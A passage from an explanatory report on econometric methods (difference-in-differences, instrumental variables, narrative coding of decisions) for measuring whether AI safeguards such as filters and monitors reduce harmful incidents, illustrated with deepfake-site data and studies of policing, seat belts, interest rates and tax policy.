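Some displacement from MrDeepfakes is likely. Ding and colleagues report that when Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018, many members moved to MrDeepfakes. But MrDeepfakes seems too small to explain most of the rise on Website A. In about seven years, 1,880 contributors made 48,734 posts there, or about 130 a week. The gap on Website A alone was more than five times that rate. Website A also had about 2,600 extra new contributors over 23 weeks, more than MrDeepfakes ever had, although someone who left and came back could count twice.

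These figures don't rule out a larger role for displacement. MrDeepfakes was probably busier in 2025 than on average, and visitors who had only watched may have started posting elsewhere. But the site's closure in May could not have caused visitors to leave in March unless they anticipated it.

Better tools also explain Website B's results more easily than displacement does. People who came from a site known for celebrity deepfakes would probably have added to the "fakes" or "celebrities" categories, but only the AI category clearly grew. The site had introduced that label recently, so its use might have grown anyway, and some users may have changed how they labelled their posts.

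Better technology does not lead to abuse at the same rate everywhere. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) gives the example of DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022 with filters, account checks and no public copy of the model. It was a large advance in realism, yet the paper reports no known evidence that anyone used it to make intimate images of specific people on a large scale. This is a single case without a comparison group, but it suggests that open tools without such safeguards matter most for the growth of deepfakes.

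If tools were improving, we can't even tell from the gaps whether the intervention raised or lowered activity. For example, if better generators would have added 1,000 posts a week to Website A, the observed gap of 737 would mean that the vote and the shutdown prevented 263 posts a week. The study does establish that deepfake activity on these sites did not collapse after the vote.

AI-generated sexual images of invented people would make a better comparison, because they are made with the same tools but fall outside the Act. If those images grew by 40% and deepfakes of real people by 50%, tools would explain most of the rise. If only deepfakes of real people grew, displacement would be more likely. Researchers could also count how many MrDeepfakes usernames appeared on the other sites after 5 May, without trying to identify anyone. To follow people who never post, they could use a panel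 like the one Brown and colleagues used.

### Studies with only two of the four cells

Other recent studies compare places that have AI rules with places that don't, but lack the figures from before the rules that a difference-in-differences estimate needs.

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) compares candidates in US states that regulate AI-generated campaign content with candidates elsewhere. Overall, it finds no association between the laws and how much AI-generated content candidates used. Federal candidates in regulated states used slightly less, but state and municipal candidates did not. A small difference in one group out of several could easily be chance, and the paper warns that its results are not evidence that the laws changed behaviour.

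Shultz, in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, searched two dozen deepfake sites for the names of about 2,200 legislators in eight democracies. In preliminary results, legislators were less likely to appear if their country had an explicit law against sexual deepfakes, which Shultz interprets as deterrence. That may be right, but laws vary by country, so the effective sample size is closer to eight than to 2,200. Deepfake makers may also prefer politicians with an international audience, regardless of their country's laws. If Shultz repeated the search after more countries had passed laws, researchers could compare the change in how often legislators appear in those countries with the change in the rest.

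## Instrumental variables

A comparison group doesn't help much if the developer that adopted a safeguard had correctly foreseen more danger than the others. The instrumental variables method uses only the differences in adoption that were produced by some outside factor, called the instrument.

### A random default

A default setting is a simple instrument. Suppose a company sells a chatbot to other businesses, which can switch a filter on or off. For each new customer, the company decides at random whether the filter starts on or off. All customers have the same number of sessions.

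| | Filter starts off | Filter starts on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers using the filter | 20% | 70% | +50 points |
| Incidents per million sessions | 100 | 80 | −20 |

The two groups differ only by chance apart from the default, so the default caused the fall of 20. But it changed filter use for only half of the customers. If the whole fall came from that half, their incidents must have fallen by twice as much:

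effect = (80 − 100) / (0.70 − 0.20) = −40 incidents per million sessions

Economists call the change in adoption the first stage. With several instruments or control variables, they usually estimate the effect with two-stage least squares. This method first predicts adoption from the instruments and controls, then relates incidents to the predicted adoption. With one random default and no controls, it gives the same estimate of −40.

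The calculation requires four conditions. *Mining Causality* (Han, 2024) defines three of them formally. Relevance means the instrument changes adoption, as the default does here. Independence means the instrument is unrelated to the other causes of incidents, which the random draw ensures. The exclusion restriction is Y(d, z) = Y(d), where Y is the number of incidents, d is whether a customer uses the filter, and z is the default. It means a customer with a given filter setting would have the same number of incidents whichever default it started with.

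Suppose the company sends an email about misuse to customers whose filter starts switched on, and they respond by training their staff, which prevents 5 incidents per million sessions. This would break the exclusion restriction. The filter would account for only 15 of the fall of 20, so its true effect would be −30, but the estimate would still be −40. Researchers can check relevance in the data, but they usually have to defend exclusion restrictions by argument. Han calls these restrictions fundamentally untestable, except where several instruments allow a partial check.

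The fourth condition, monotonicity, requires that the default never leads anyone to do the opposite. This fails if, for example, 60% of customers follow the default, 10% always use the filter, 20% never do, and 10% distrust the vendor and reverse whatever it chose. Turning the default on still raises adoption from 20% to 70%. But if the filter prevents 20 incidents per million sessions among customers who follow the default and 140 among those who reverse it, turning the default on raises incidents by 0.1 × 140 − 0.6 × 20 = 2 per million sessions. The estimated effect of the filter is then 2 / 0.5 = +4 incidents per million sessions, so a filter that protects everyone appears slightly harmful.

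Few customers would respond to a default this way. This is more plausible with a law, because some developers might replace a strong voluntary filter with the weaker one the law requires.

### Whom the estimate describes

If monotonicity holds, the customers in the original example fall into three groups. One fifth use the filter whatever the default, three tenths never use it, and half follow the default. The −40 applies only to the half that follow it, which is why economists call it a local average treatment effect. These figures would produce the totals above:

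| Customers | Share | Incidents per million without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the filter | 20% | unknown | 110 |
| Follow the default | 50% | 120 | 80 |
| Never use the filter | 30% | 60 | unknown |

The company could work out all the known rates from its records. Customers who switch the filter off when it starts on have 60 incidents per million sessions. When the filter starts off, the customers without it are a mix of followers and refusers and average 97.5, so the followers must have a rate of 120.

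The filter cuts incidents by a third among customers who follow the default, but a plain comparison would have suggested that it raises them by 13%. Among customers whose filter was off by default, those who turned it on had 110 incidents per million sessions and those who didn't had 97.5.

We can't tell from the records how many incidents the filter would prevent among the refusers. This matters if the filter is already on by default and a government wants to make it compulsory, because only the refusers would have to change. If they use the chatbot for tasks like proofreading brochures, the filter might prevent only 5 incidents per million sessions. A government that expected 40 would overestimate the benefit eightfold.

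### How small violations become large errors

In the earlier model of confounding by capability, a plain comparison gave a slope of +0.55 when the true effect was −0.4. The variable z in that model represents the influences on adoption other than capability, such as the date of a planned software update. If the analyst can observe z, it is a valid instrument. When z rises by one unit, safeguards rise by one unit and log incidents fall by 0.4, so the estimate is −0.4 / 1 = −0.4, and the analyst doesn't need to measure capability to get it.

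Now suppose the update also adds a new feature, so that each unit of z directly raises log incidents by 0.2. The estimate becomes −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2, and a safeguard that cuts incidents by 33% appears to cut them by 18%. In general,

estimate = true effect + (direct effect of the instrument / first stage)

Dividing by a small first stage magnifies the bias from any direct effect of the instrument on recorded incidents. Suppose z is a law that raises safeguards by only 0.1 units but also makes companies report more, which raises recorded incidents by about 5%, a direct effect of 0.05. The estimate is then −0.4 + 0.05 / 0.1 = +0.1. This violation is a quarter as large as the previous one but biases the estimate more, and the safeguard now appears to raise incidents by 11%.

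A slight failure of independence causes a similar problem. If z and capability had a correlation of 0.11 in the original model, the estimate would be about −0.19, less than half the true effect. A larger sample would not fix either problem.

### Weak instruments

An instrument with a small first stage can give a misleading estimate even when it satisfies every other condition. In any sample, the instrument will be slightly correlated with capability by chance, and dividing by a small first stage magnifies the resulting error. When researchers combine many weak instruments, the estimate also tends towards the biased plain comparison.

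The usual check for weak instruments is an F-statistic, which compares how well the instruments predict adoption with how well they would predict it by chance. For a single instrument, F is the square of the ratio of the first-stage estimate to its standard error. If a default raises adoption by 2 percentage points with a standard error of 1 point, F is 4. A common rule of thumb is that F should be at least 10. Passing the test shows only that the instrument changes adoption, so an instrument with an F of 500 can still violate the exclusion restriction.

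The Anderson–Rubin test remains reliable when the instrument is weak. It checks whether the data are consistent with a proposed effect. To test an effect of −60 in the default example, we add back 60 incidents per million sessions for every customer with the filter. If −60 were right, the two groups should then have the same average, apart from chance. The averages are 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 112 and 80 + 0.7 × 60 = 122, so with enough data we can reject −60. For an effect of −40, both averages are 108, so the test does not reject it.

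If the default had raised adoption only from 20% to 21%, incidents would have fallen from 100 to 99.6. Testing an effect of −60 would then give 112 and 112.2, which are almost impossible to tell apart. The test would produce a very wide, sometimes infinite, range of possible effects, accurately reflecting how little the data could establish.

Weak instruments are a particular problem when harm is rare, because they increase an already large sample requirement. In the earlier calculation, a randomised trial needed about 15 million sessions per group to detect a 30% cut in a harm that occurs once in 100,000 sessions. If a random default raises filter use from 0% to 50%, the difference in harm rates between the groups halves, and each group needs about 65 million sessions. If it raises use from 0% to 10%, each group needs about 1.7 billion.

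### Elections and police numbers

Studies of policing face much the same problem as studies of AI safeguards, because cities hire more officers when crime rises or when they expect it to. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, cite a 1988 survey in which 18 of 22 papers found either a positive relationship between police and crime or none.

Levitt (1997), in *Using Electoral Cycles in Police Hiring to Estimate the Effect of Police*, used elections as an instrument. According to NBER's *The Economics of Crime and the Criminal Justice System*, police forces in large US cities grew by about 2% in years with an election for mayor or governor and not at all in other years, apparently because incumbents wanted to look tough on crime. In a working paper version, Levitt (1995) had called elections "ideal instruments", as long as the analysis controlled for changes in other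 social spending. Using data on 59 cities from 1970 to 1992, he estimated that 10% more police meant about 14% less violent crime.

McCrary's 2002 comment traced this result to a programming error, as he recounts in *Are Big Cities More Dangerous?* (2019). Levitt had meant to give the most weight to crimes whose numbers are stable from year to year. His program did the opposite, so murder, the most erratic of the seven crimes he studied, dominated the estimate for violent crime. With the correct weights, 10% more police meant about 8% less violent crime, with a margin of error from 20% less to 4% more. None of the seven crimes showed a significant effect.

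The instrument was also weak. McCrary reports F-statistics between 5 and 7, and elections explained only about 2% of the variation in police growth. When he collected the mayoral election dates again, they differed substantially from Levitt's for 33 of the 59 cities. The new dates predicted hiring slightly better, but the estimates of the effect on crime became even less precise. He concluded that these data were not enough to estimate the effect of police on crime, though he still considers the general approach sound.

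In his reply, which Di Tella and Schargrodsky quote, Levitt asked whether other strategies could do better if electoral cycles offer only suggestive evidence.

Di Tella and Schargrodsky also doubt the exclusion restriction. Elections may change how hard the police work, how they record crime, and how judges and prosecutors behave. Because the first stage is small, with elections raising police numbers by only 2%, even a small effect of this kind could substantially bias the estimate. Suppose 1% more police reduces crime by 0.4%, so the extra officers in an election year reduce it by 0.8%. If tougher judges reduce crime by another 0.8%, the estimated effect of 1% more police doubles to a 0.8% reduction.

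### Seat belt laws

Cohen and Einav used seat belt laws as instruments for belt use and had a much larger first stage. Belt use rose by about 11 percentage points where police could fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else, and by about 22 points where police could stop drivers just for not wearing a belt. Each increase was about nine times its standard error, which would give an F-statistic of more than 80 for either kind of law alone.

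Using the laws as instruments raised the estimated benefit of 1% more belt use from 0.05% to 0.13% fewer occupant deaths. When Cohen and Einav instead used a telephone survey of belt use to correct for errors in the roadside counts, the estimate rose from 0.05% to about 0.10%. They infer that roughly half of the gap between the original and instrumented estimates came from measurement error rather than endogeneity. An instrument could help in the same way if researchers had only patchy records of which AI systems were really running a filter, as long as the errors in the records were random.

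Two kinds of law also allow a rough version of the check Han mentions. The weaker laws were associated with about 4% fewer occupant deaths and the stricter laws with about 6% fewer. Dividing these by the increases in belt use gives 0.4% and 0.3% fewer deaths per percentage point, which agree within the margin of error. This is reassuring, but the estimates could also agree if publicity campaigns accompanied both kinds of law and made people drive more carefully roughly in proportion to the increase in belt use.

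In one version of Cohen and Einav's analysis, the stricter laws were associated with about 9% more deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, even with belt use held constant. The increase disappeared in another version. They suspect that something other than belt use was responsible but do not know what. If the stricter laws changed road safety in some way other than through belt use, they may also have affected people inside cars, which would violate the exclusion restriction and bias the main estimate.

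A similar check would be useful for AI. If an instrument for a chatbot filter appears to reduce billing errors, which the filter can't prevent, the instrument is probably affecting incidents through something other than the filter.

The estimate also applies only to drivers who put on a belt because of a law. Cohen and Einav calculate that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's figure of 5,536. But many of the people who would have to start wearing belts had not done so under existing laws, and earlier studies had found that cautious people were more likely to comply. Those still unbelted may crash more often, so belts could save more lives among them than the estimate implies. Cohen and Einav looked for evidence that the effect depended on how many people already wore belts and found none.

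### Police guards after a bombing

In July 1994 a bomb destroyed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires and killed 85 people. A week later the government posted police around the clock at more than 270 Jewish and Muslim institutions across Argentina. The threat of terrorism, rather than car theft, determined where the officers went, so Di Tella and Schargrodsky compared car thefts on 37 guarded blocks with thefts elsewhere in the same three neighbourhoods, before and after the guards arrived.

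Di Tella and Schargrodsky use difference-in-differences, with no separate first stage, but as in an instrumental variables design, they rely on protection that arrived for an unrelated reason. They found that thefts on guarded blocks fell by 75% relative to blocks more than two blocks from any guarded building. They found no effect one or two blocks from the guards.

Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, accept that the guards' locations had little to do with expected car theft but argue that other things changed too. The government restricted parking outside the guarded buildings, which would reduce thefts there even if the officers did nothing. Di Tella and Schargrodsky estimated that the ban affected little of the parking space, but Donohue and colleagues see little evidence for this. Some officers also came from local stations, which may have left other blocks less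 protected, and thieves may have moved elsewhere.

To check whether guarding had displaced thefts to nearby blocks, Donohue and colleagues separated blocks within three blocks of a guarded building from those farther away, and matched blocks with the same earlier pattern of thefts. Thefts rose on the nearby blocks relative to the guarded ones, while thefts on guarded and distant blocks were indistinguishable. The researchers consider this consistent with displacement but say the data do not support firm conclusions.

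Displacement is hard to detect here because the extra thefts would be spread over so many blocks. The guards appeared to prevent about 0.08 thefts per block each month, or about 3 a month across 37 blocks. If all of those thefts had moved to the 557 nearby blocks, each would have had about one extra theft every 16 years. Displacement would be hard to detect for the same reason if a filter drove a few hundred abusers away from one chatbot and spread them over all the others.

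### Candidate instruments for AI safeguards

Finding an instrument takes knowledge of how people make decisions. Han had GPT-4, now an old model, play the person making a decision and list factors that would influence the choice without otherwise affecting the outcome. Economists rated some of its suggestions as new and at least as valid as established instruments. A developer's safety team could list such factors for decisions about its own filters, though someone would still have to defend their validity.

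Instruments for AI adoption don't work as instruments for safeguard adoption. *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (Wang and Wu, 2025) uses local government policies as an exogenous shock to AI adoption among 1,800 Chinese startups. Such a policy might also lead companies to buy filters, but it would increase their use of AI too, creating more opportunities for incidents.

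**Rollout order.** When a company gives a filter to some customers before others, the order can be a good instrument if it depends on the alphabet or a random draw. Engineers may instead start with the customers who face the most abuse, which makes the filter look worse, or with small, undemanding ones, which makes it look better. Comparing the two groups' incident rates before the rollout can reveal such choices, but it can't reveal a choice based on a forecast that one group's risk will rise. A bigger problem may arise if the same software update also contains a stronger model, because early customers then get both and the estimate combines their effects. The company could avoid this by releasing the filter separately.

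**Vendor defaults.** Businesses often reach a model through a cloud vendor, and vendors may set different safeguard defaults. Comparing the customers of two vendors is not very convincing, because a cautious business may choose the stricter vendor and the two may offer different models. A change in one vendor's default is more useful, because businesses that opened accounts just before and just after the change are probably similar, unless the vendor acted because abuse was rising or a more capable model was about to arrive. Randomising the default for new accounts removes that doubt and still lets customers choose their own setting. Of the six candidates, a company could most easily make this one valid by design.

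**Filter outages.** A broken server can switch a filter off without anyone deciding that the risk was low. But filters may also fail because traffic is unusually heavy or attackers have overloaded them, and incidents are more likely at those times even with a working filter. An outage may also disable the monitor that records incidents. If the chatbot refuses every request when its filter fails, there is no unfiltered use to study. The best case would be a hardware fault that affects only the filter, because the analyst could compare incidents during the fault with those in the same hours of other weeks.

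Even then, an outage is usually too short for the analyst to study rare harms, so the analyst would have to count a surrogate such as bad answers. Users also have no time to learn that the filter is off, so the analyst can't use an outage to estimate how abusers or careless customers would behave if the filter were removed permanently.

**Legal size thresholds.** A law might require a monitor only for chatbots with more than a million users. Chatbots just above the threshold should resemble those just below it, so being above it could serve as an instrument. But companies may choose which side to be on, which would bias the estimate. Suppose the monitor has no effect, and 20 chatbots just below the threshold and 20 just above it all have 100 incidents per million sessions. Ten riskier chatbots, with 160 incidents each, then limit their growth to stay below the threshold. The average below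 rises to 120, while the average above stays at 100. If the law raises the use of monitors by 50 percentage points, the estimated effect is −20 / 0.5 = −40 incidents per million sessions, although the true effect is zero.

An unusual number of chatbots just below the threshold would be a warning sign that developers may be deliberately staying under it. If the threshold is based on the computing power used to train a model, which is closely related to capability, the comparison has to be limited to models very near the threshold, and there may be only a handful of them. If reporting duties start at the same threshold as the safeguard, the exclusion restriction fails for recorded incidents.

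Differences between national or state laws could serve as an instrument, much as seat belt laws did for Cohen and Einav, but AI services cross borders more easily than cars do. A developer may apply the strictest law everywhere, which leaves almost no first stage, or withdraw from places with strict laws, as Pornhub did, which changes exposure. Legislators may also act because harm is rising or because they expect more capable systems. Even if the timing of a law is unrelated to risk, the law may bring fines, publicity and a duty to report along with the filter. In the earlier example, where the first stage was small, a 5% increase in reporting was enough to reverse the sign of the estimate. A law that changes only one safeguard, after years of consistent reporting, would be a much better instrument than a broad AI act.

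**Peers' adoption.** The share of rivals with filters is the least promising candidate, although it will probably predict adoption well because a developer may add a filter in response to its rivals. Rivals' models tend to improve at the same time as the developer's own, and a new way around refusals can threaten all of them at once, so rivals' adoption is correlated with the developer's own capability and risk. Rivals' filters also affect the developer directly by driving abusers to its models. All of this would make the filter look less effective than it is. If companies share information about banned accounts, that would create a bias in the other direction, and an analyst would have little basis for deciding which was larger.

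A company that could use two of these instruments could compare the results, but a disagreement would be hard to interpret because both instruments could be valid and still measure different effects. For the same filter, a random default might give an estimate of −40 and an outage −15. The default estimate reflects customers who leave their settings alone, and their users have months to adapt. The outage estimate reflects every customer who had the filter on, including those who sought it out, and the outage ends before most users notice.

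## Narrative methods, which sort decisions by motive

An analyst who can't find a good instrument can instead use a narrative method, which relies on documents to identify decisions made for reasons unrelated to current or expected risk. Economists have used such methods mainly to study interest rates and taxes, which policymakers also tend to change when they expect trouble.

Central banks raise interest rates when they expect inflation. If some of that inflation arrives anyway, prices rise after rates do, and higher rates appear to cause inflation. Romer and Romer (2004), in *A New Measure of Monetary Shocks*, call this the "price puzzle" and cite a 1992 paper by Christopher Sims as an earlier example. In their US data for 1970 to 1996, prices seemed to be about 1% higher four years after a one-percentage-point rise in the federal funds rate, which banks pay to borrow from one another overnight.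 Similarly, if a developer tightens its filters just before releasing a riskier model, incidents can rise afterward and the tighter filters can appear to cause them.

### Removing what the forecasts predict

Romer and Romer dealt with the puzzle by removing the part of each rate change that responded to the economic outlook. They first used minutes, transcripts and internal memos to work out what change the policy committee of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had intended at each meeting. They used intended changes because the actual rate also moves for reasons unrelated to policy.

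They then regressed the intended changes on forecasts that the Fed's staff had typically issued six days before the meeting. The regression has 18 explanatory variables: the interest rate before the meeting, the forecast of current unemployment, forecasts of growth and inflation for four quarters each, and the amount by which each of those eight forecasts had changed since the last meeting. In outline,

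intended rate change = usual response to the forecasts + shock

The forecasts explained 28% of the variation in intended changes. The rest is the shock, the only part Romer and Romer used to estimate the effects of policy. It came from factors such as politics and officials' beliefs about how the economy works, tolerance of inflation, concern about the exchange rate, and moods.

A shock can have the opposite sign from the rate change. In 1977 and 1978 the Fed raised rates, but by less than it usually did when forecasts showed rapid growth and high inflation. Romer and Romer therefore count those years as a loosening. By the same reasoning, a developer that adds a weak filter to a model it believes to be very dangerous has been less cautious than usual, even though it has added a safeguard.

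Replacing the actual rate with the shocks removed the price puzzle. A rise of one percentage point left prices 5.9% lower after four years, with a margin of error from 3.7% to 8.0%. The largest fall in industrial output was 4.3%, compared with 2.4% using the actual rate. The margins of error for the two output estimates overlap considerably, so the evidence of bias is much stronger for prices.

The method depends on the staff forecasts containing nearly everything the committee knew about the future. Cochrane (2004), in *Comments on "A new measure of monetary shocks"*, argues that they do and calls them "sufficient statistics" for the Fed's information. Romer and Romer could check this for 35 meetings by comparing the staff's forecasts with those of the committee members. The two differed on average by about a quarter of a percentage point for growth and inflation, so the members seem to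 have had little information that the staff lacked.

### Sorting tax changes by motive

A plain comparison of tax revenue and output is also misleading. The two tend to rise together because people who earn more pay more tax, as NBER's *Tax Increases Reduce GDP* explains. Most tax decisions have no similar set of forecasts, so Romer and Romer (2010), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Tax Changes*, sorted them by motive.

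For every significant US tax change from 1945 to 2007, Romer and Romer read presidential speeches, economic reports and the reports of congressional committees. They gave each change one of four motives:

| Motive | Example | Used in the estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Offset a change in government spending | Payroll tax rise to fund Medicare, 1965 | No |
| Return growth to normal | Tax cut during the 1975 recession | No |
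| Reduce a deficit inherited from the past | Clinton's tax rise, 1993 | Yes |
| Serve a long-run goal, such as faster growth or fairness | Kennedy–Johnson tax cut, 1964 | Yes |

The tax cuts of 1964 and 1975 were both meant to help the economy, but they differed in why the government acted when it did. In 1975, officials expected output to keep falling. President Kennedy had said explicitly that he was not proposing a quick cut to prevent a recession, and the economy was still expanding when the 1964 cut became law.

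Some decisions have two motives. George W. Bush proposed a large tax cut in the 2000 campaign, when growth was normal. By the time Congress passed it in June 2001, many people feared a recession, and the bill included an immediate rebate. Romer and Romer excluded the cuts for 2001 that Congress had added because of the recession and kept the cuts for later years.

They judged 54 quarterly tax changes to be unrelated to the state of the economy. Using only these changes, they estimated that a tax rise of 1% of GDP lowered output by up to 3.08%. The largest estimated fall was 1.43% when they used all legislated changes, and 1.10% when they used a common measure, tax revenue adjusted for the business cycle.

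The gap is smaller when the sample starts in 1955, which leaves out the tax rises of the Korean War. The estimate is then 2.63% for the selected changes and 2.36% for all legislated ones. Sorting by motive made little difference in this period, when few large tax changes came with an economic shock as big as a war. It would matter more for AI if most safeguards are responses to danger.

### Limits on risky lending

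The closest precedent for AI safeguards is macroprudential policy, the rules governments use to prevent financial crises. Regulators often tighten these rules when risky lending grows, just as developers add safeguards when their models become more dangerous.

In *The macroeconomic effects of macroprudential policy*, Richter, Schularick and Shim (2018) studied limits on the share of a home's value that a buyer can borrow. They found 92 changes to these limits in 56 economies between 1990 and 2012, and read press releases, annual reports and regulations to learn the purpose of each. They dropped three changes because regulators had mentioned economic growth. After combining changes made in the same quarter and leaving out those whose size they could not measure, they had 53.

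They estimate that lowering the limit by 10 percentage points, say from 80% to 70%, reduced GDP by 1.1% after four years. The margin of error runs from roughly a 3.6% fall to a 1.4% rise, so 53 decisions in 56 economies were too few for a precise estimate.

Most of the regulators' stated aims concerned house prices, mortgage lending or risk-taking. These motives are acceptable in a study of GDP but not in one of house prices, because a regulator that lowers the limit when house prices are soaring is responding to the outcome being studied. For house prices and credit, Richter and colleagues instead estimated how likely each country was to tighten in each quarter, and gave more weight to cases in which the decision was hard to predict. Both credit and house prices fell after tightening, but this method corrects only for the risks that the researchers could measure.

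The same distinction makes narrative methods harder to use for AI safeguards than for taxes. Companies usually add filters to prevent incidents, the outcome we want to study. We can't discard every decision that aimed to reduce harm, because hardly any would remain. We have to separate decisions prompted by a change in risk from those that served an ongoing safety goal and could just as easily have been made a year earlier or later.

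Fernández-Gallardo, Lloyd and Manuel (2026), in *The Transmission of Macroprudential Policy in the Tails*, sort policy actions in a similar way. They started with about 480 actions by 12 European countries from 1990 to 2017 and excluded the roughly 10% that regulators designed to adjust as cyclical risk changed. For example, the Bank of England announced in March 2016 that it would raise a capital requirement as credit grew, then cut the requirement in July after the vote to leave the European Union. The remaining actions dealt with lasting weaknesses in the financial system. Tightening had almost no effect on typical GDP growth but made both very low and very high growth less likely.

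The remaining actions may still depend partly on risk. Many of the British ones followed the financial crisis of 2007–09. If countries reform after a crisis and would have recovered anyway, the recovery will look like an effect of the reforms, just as a useless filter looks effective when a company adds it after an unusually bad month. Reassuringly, the researchers found no significant movement in credit before the actions. But when they tried to predict the actions from two years of earlier data, they found a weak sign that tightening was more common after slow credit growth, as we would expect if countries reformed after the crisis.

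In *The Macroeconomic Effects of Macroprudential Policy*, a separate paper with the same main title, Rojas, Vegh and Vuletin studied changes in the share of deposits that banks in Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay had to keep in reserve. They used International Monetary Fund and central bank reports from the time to decide whether each change was a response to the business cycle. They conclude that ignoring this distinction biases the estimated effects.

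### A way to code decisions about AI safeguards

An analyst could adapt these procedures to AI. The following protocol is a proposal, and its details would need testing on real decisions.

The analyst begins with a list of every decision to add, strengthen, weaken, postpone or remove a safeguard, including those that attracted no attention. The best sources are documents written before anyone knew the result, such as release notes, risk reports, minutes of launch meetings, engineers' change logs and legislative debates. Interviews a year later are less reliable because people may remember the reason that makes them look best.

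Two coders then give each decision a motive.

| Reason for acting at that time | Example | Main analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Recent incidents | A company adds a filter after a wave of deepfakes | Exclude |
| Expected risk | Tests suggest that a new model could help attackers | Exclude |
| A change in use | A company adds a monitor before selling to schools | Exclude |
| Routine engineering or cost | A planned software update extends a filter to older products | Keep |
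| A date fixed long before | A law adopted two years ago takes effect | Keep, with checks for anticipation |
| Mixed or unclear | Documents give several reasons or none | Exclude |

The coders should work separately and not know how many incidents followed. A coder who knows that incidents rose after a company added a filter may conclude that the company had foreseen the danger. An assistant could remove later events from the documents, although this won't help with famous cases, where the coders probably already know what happened.

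Agreement between the coders shows whether the categories are clear enough to use. Suppose they sort 50 decisions into "related to risk" and "unrelated". They agree that 30 are related and 12 are unrelated, and each calls four decisions unrelated that the other calls related. They agree in 84% of cases, but they would agree in about 56% by chance, since each calls 34 decisions related and 16 unrelated. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

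kappa = (0.84 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565) = 0.63

The value is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The analyst could use the 12 undisputed decisions for the main estimate and check whether adding the 8 disputed ones changes it.

Each decision also needs a size. Richter and colleagues gave less weight to rules that covered only some loans, so a rule on foreign-currency loans, for example, got half weight. Similarly, a filter that covers a tenth of a company's sessions could count as 0.1 of a filter that covers them all.

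Finally, the analyst should record both when the developer announced the safeguard and when it took effect. Economists differ on which date to use. Fernández-Gallardo and colleagues use the announcement, because banks may respond before a rule applies. Romer and Romer found that output followed the timing of tax changes more closely than the timing of news about them. A filter can affect incidents before it is running only if its announcement changes behaviour.

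### Six decisions

Several decisions discussed earlier show how the coding would work. The codes below are provisional, since two independent coders with access to internal documents might code the decisions differently.

| Decision | Apparent reason for acting then | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise stops operating its driverless taxis, October 2023 | A taxi hit and dragged a pedestrian | Recent incidents |
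| Tesla changes its Autopilot software, December 2023 | A regulator had reviewed hundreds of crashes | Recent incidents |
| Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, May 2025 | The company could not rule out that the model needed them | Expected risk |
| OpenAI changes how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, October 2025 | The aim is clear, but the reason for the timing is not | Unclear |
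| X restricts Grok's images, January 2026 | Users were making sexualised images of real people | Recent incidents |
| US platforms must remove intimate images on request, May 2026 | Congress had given them a year to prepare | Date fixed long before |

OpenAI's update is hard to code by motive for the same reason that the tax cuts of 1964 and 1975 are easy to confuse. Wanting to respond better to people in distress is consistent with either a long-planned improvement or a reaction to growing harm. Meeting notes could show which it was if they recorded why the update came in October.

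Only the duty to remove images began on a date that did not depend on risk at the time. But Congress may have acted because sexual deepfakes were spreading, and if they were still spreading a year later, incidents would have been rising when the duty began. The analyst would have to account for that trend. The duty also began on the same day for all covered platforms, so it provides only one event, however many platforms the analyst studies.

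These six decisions probably make the method look less promising than it is, because they all made the news, which mostly covers safeguards that follow an accident or accompany a powerful new model. A company's own change log might contain dozens of routine decisions, such as extending a filter to an older product because engineers were replacing its software anyway.

Delays could be useful too. If a legislature postpones a monitoring duty because the committee writing the technical standards is late, the delay may be unrelated to risk. The analyst could then compare the systems affected by the delay with similar ones that had to install monitors on time. But legislators may also postpone a duty because the danger seems smaller than they thought, so the coders would have to read the debates as well as the official explanation. If most companies have already installed their monitors, the delay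 will change very little.

### From coded decisions to an estimate

Once the analyst has a list of usable decisions, a method called local projection can show how the effect develops over time. The economist Òscar Jordà introduced it in 2005, and Richter and colleagues used it for their lending limits. The analyst runs a separate regression for each length of time after the decision. For AI safeguards, the regression for h months could be

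log incidents h months after − log incidents the month before = βₕ × safeguard + developer effect + month effect + controls + error

"Incidents" here means incidents per million sessions, and "safeguard" is the size of the developer's safeguard change that month, or zero if there was none. The developer and month effects are fixed. Because the outcome is the change in incidents, the developer effect removes each developer's usual growth in incidents. The controls include earlier incidents and the model's capability before the developer considered the safeguard. The coefficient βₕ is the estimated effect of the safeguard after h months.

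Suppose several developers extend a filter for routine reasons, while others with the same initial rate of incidents make no change.

| Incidents per million sessions | Month before | 1 month after | 3 months after | 12 months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that extended the filter | 100 | 80 | 77 | 126 |
| Other developers | 100 | 100 | 110 | 140 |
| Reduction due to the filter | | 20% | 30% | 10% |

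Without controls, each column is a difference-in-differences estimate in percentages. After a year, incidents at the filtered companies are higher than before, but still 10% lower than they would have been without the filter. A single average for the year would hide that the benefit grows at first and then shrinks, perhaps because abusers learn how to avoid the filter.

The analyst can run the same regression for the months before the decision, as Fernández-Gallardo and colleagues did for the four quarters before each policy change. If incidents were already rising faster at the companies that later extended the filter, the decisions were probably less routine than the documents suggest.

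It is less clear what to do with comparison companies that add their own filters during the year. Keeping them makes the first group's filters look less effective. But companies often add filters when danger is rising, so dropping them may leave only companies that had an unusually calm year. The analyst could estimate the effect both ways and rely mostly on the first few months, when fewer companies will have changed their safeguards.

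Serious incidents may also be so rare that many months have none, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The analyst would then have to model the counts directly or use a more frequent outcome, such as bad answers, as a surrogate.

### Risk evaluations in the place of forecasts

Many developers test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it. These evaluations could serve the same purpose as the Fed's staff forecasts. The analyst would regress the strictness of each model's safeguards on its evaluation results, then use the variation in strictness that the results don't explain to estimate the effect on incidents. This too is a proposal, but a small example shows why it could work.

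Recall the developer that correctly foresees next year's risk, r, and adds half a unit of safeguards for each unit of it:

s = 0.5r + v

y = −0.4s + r

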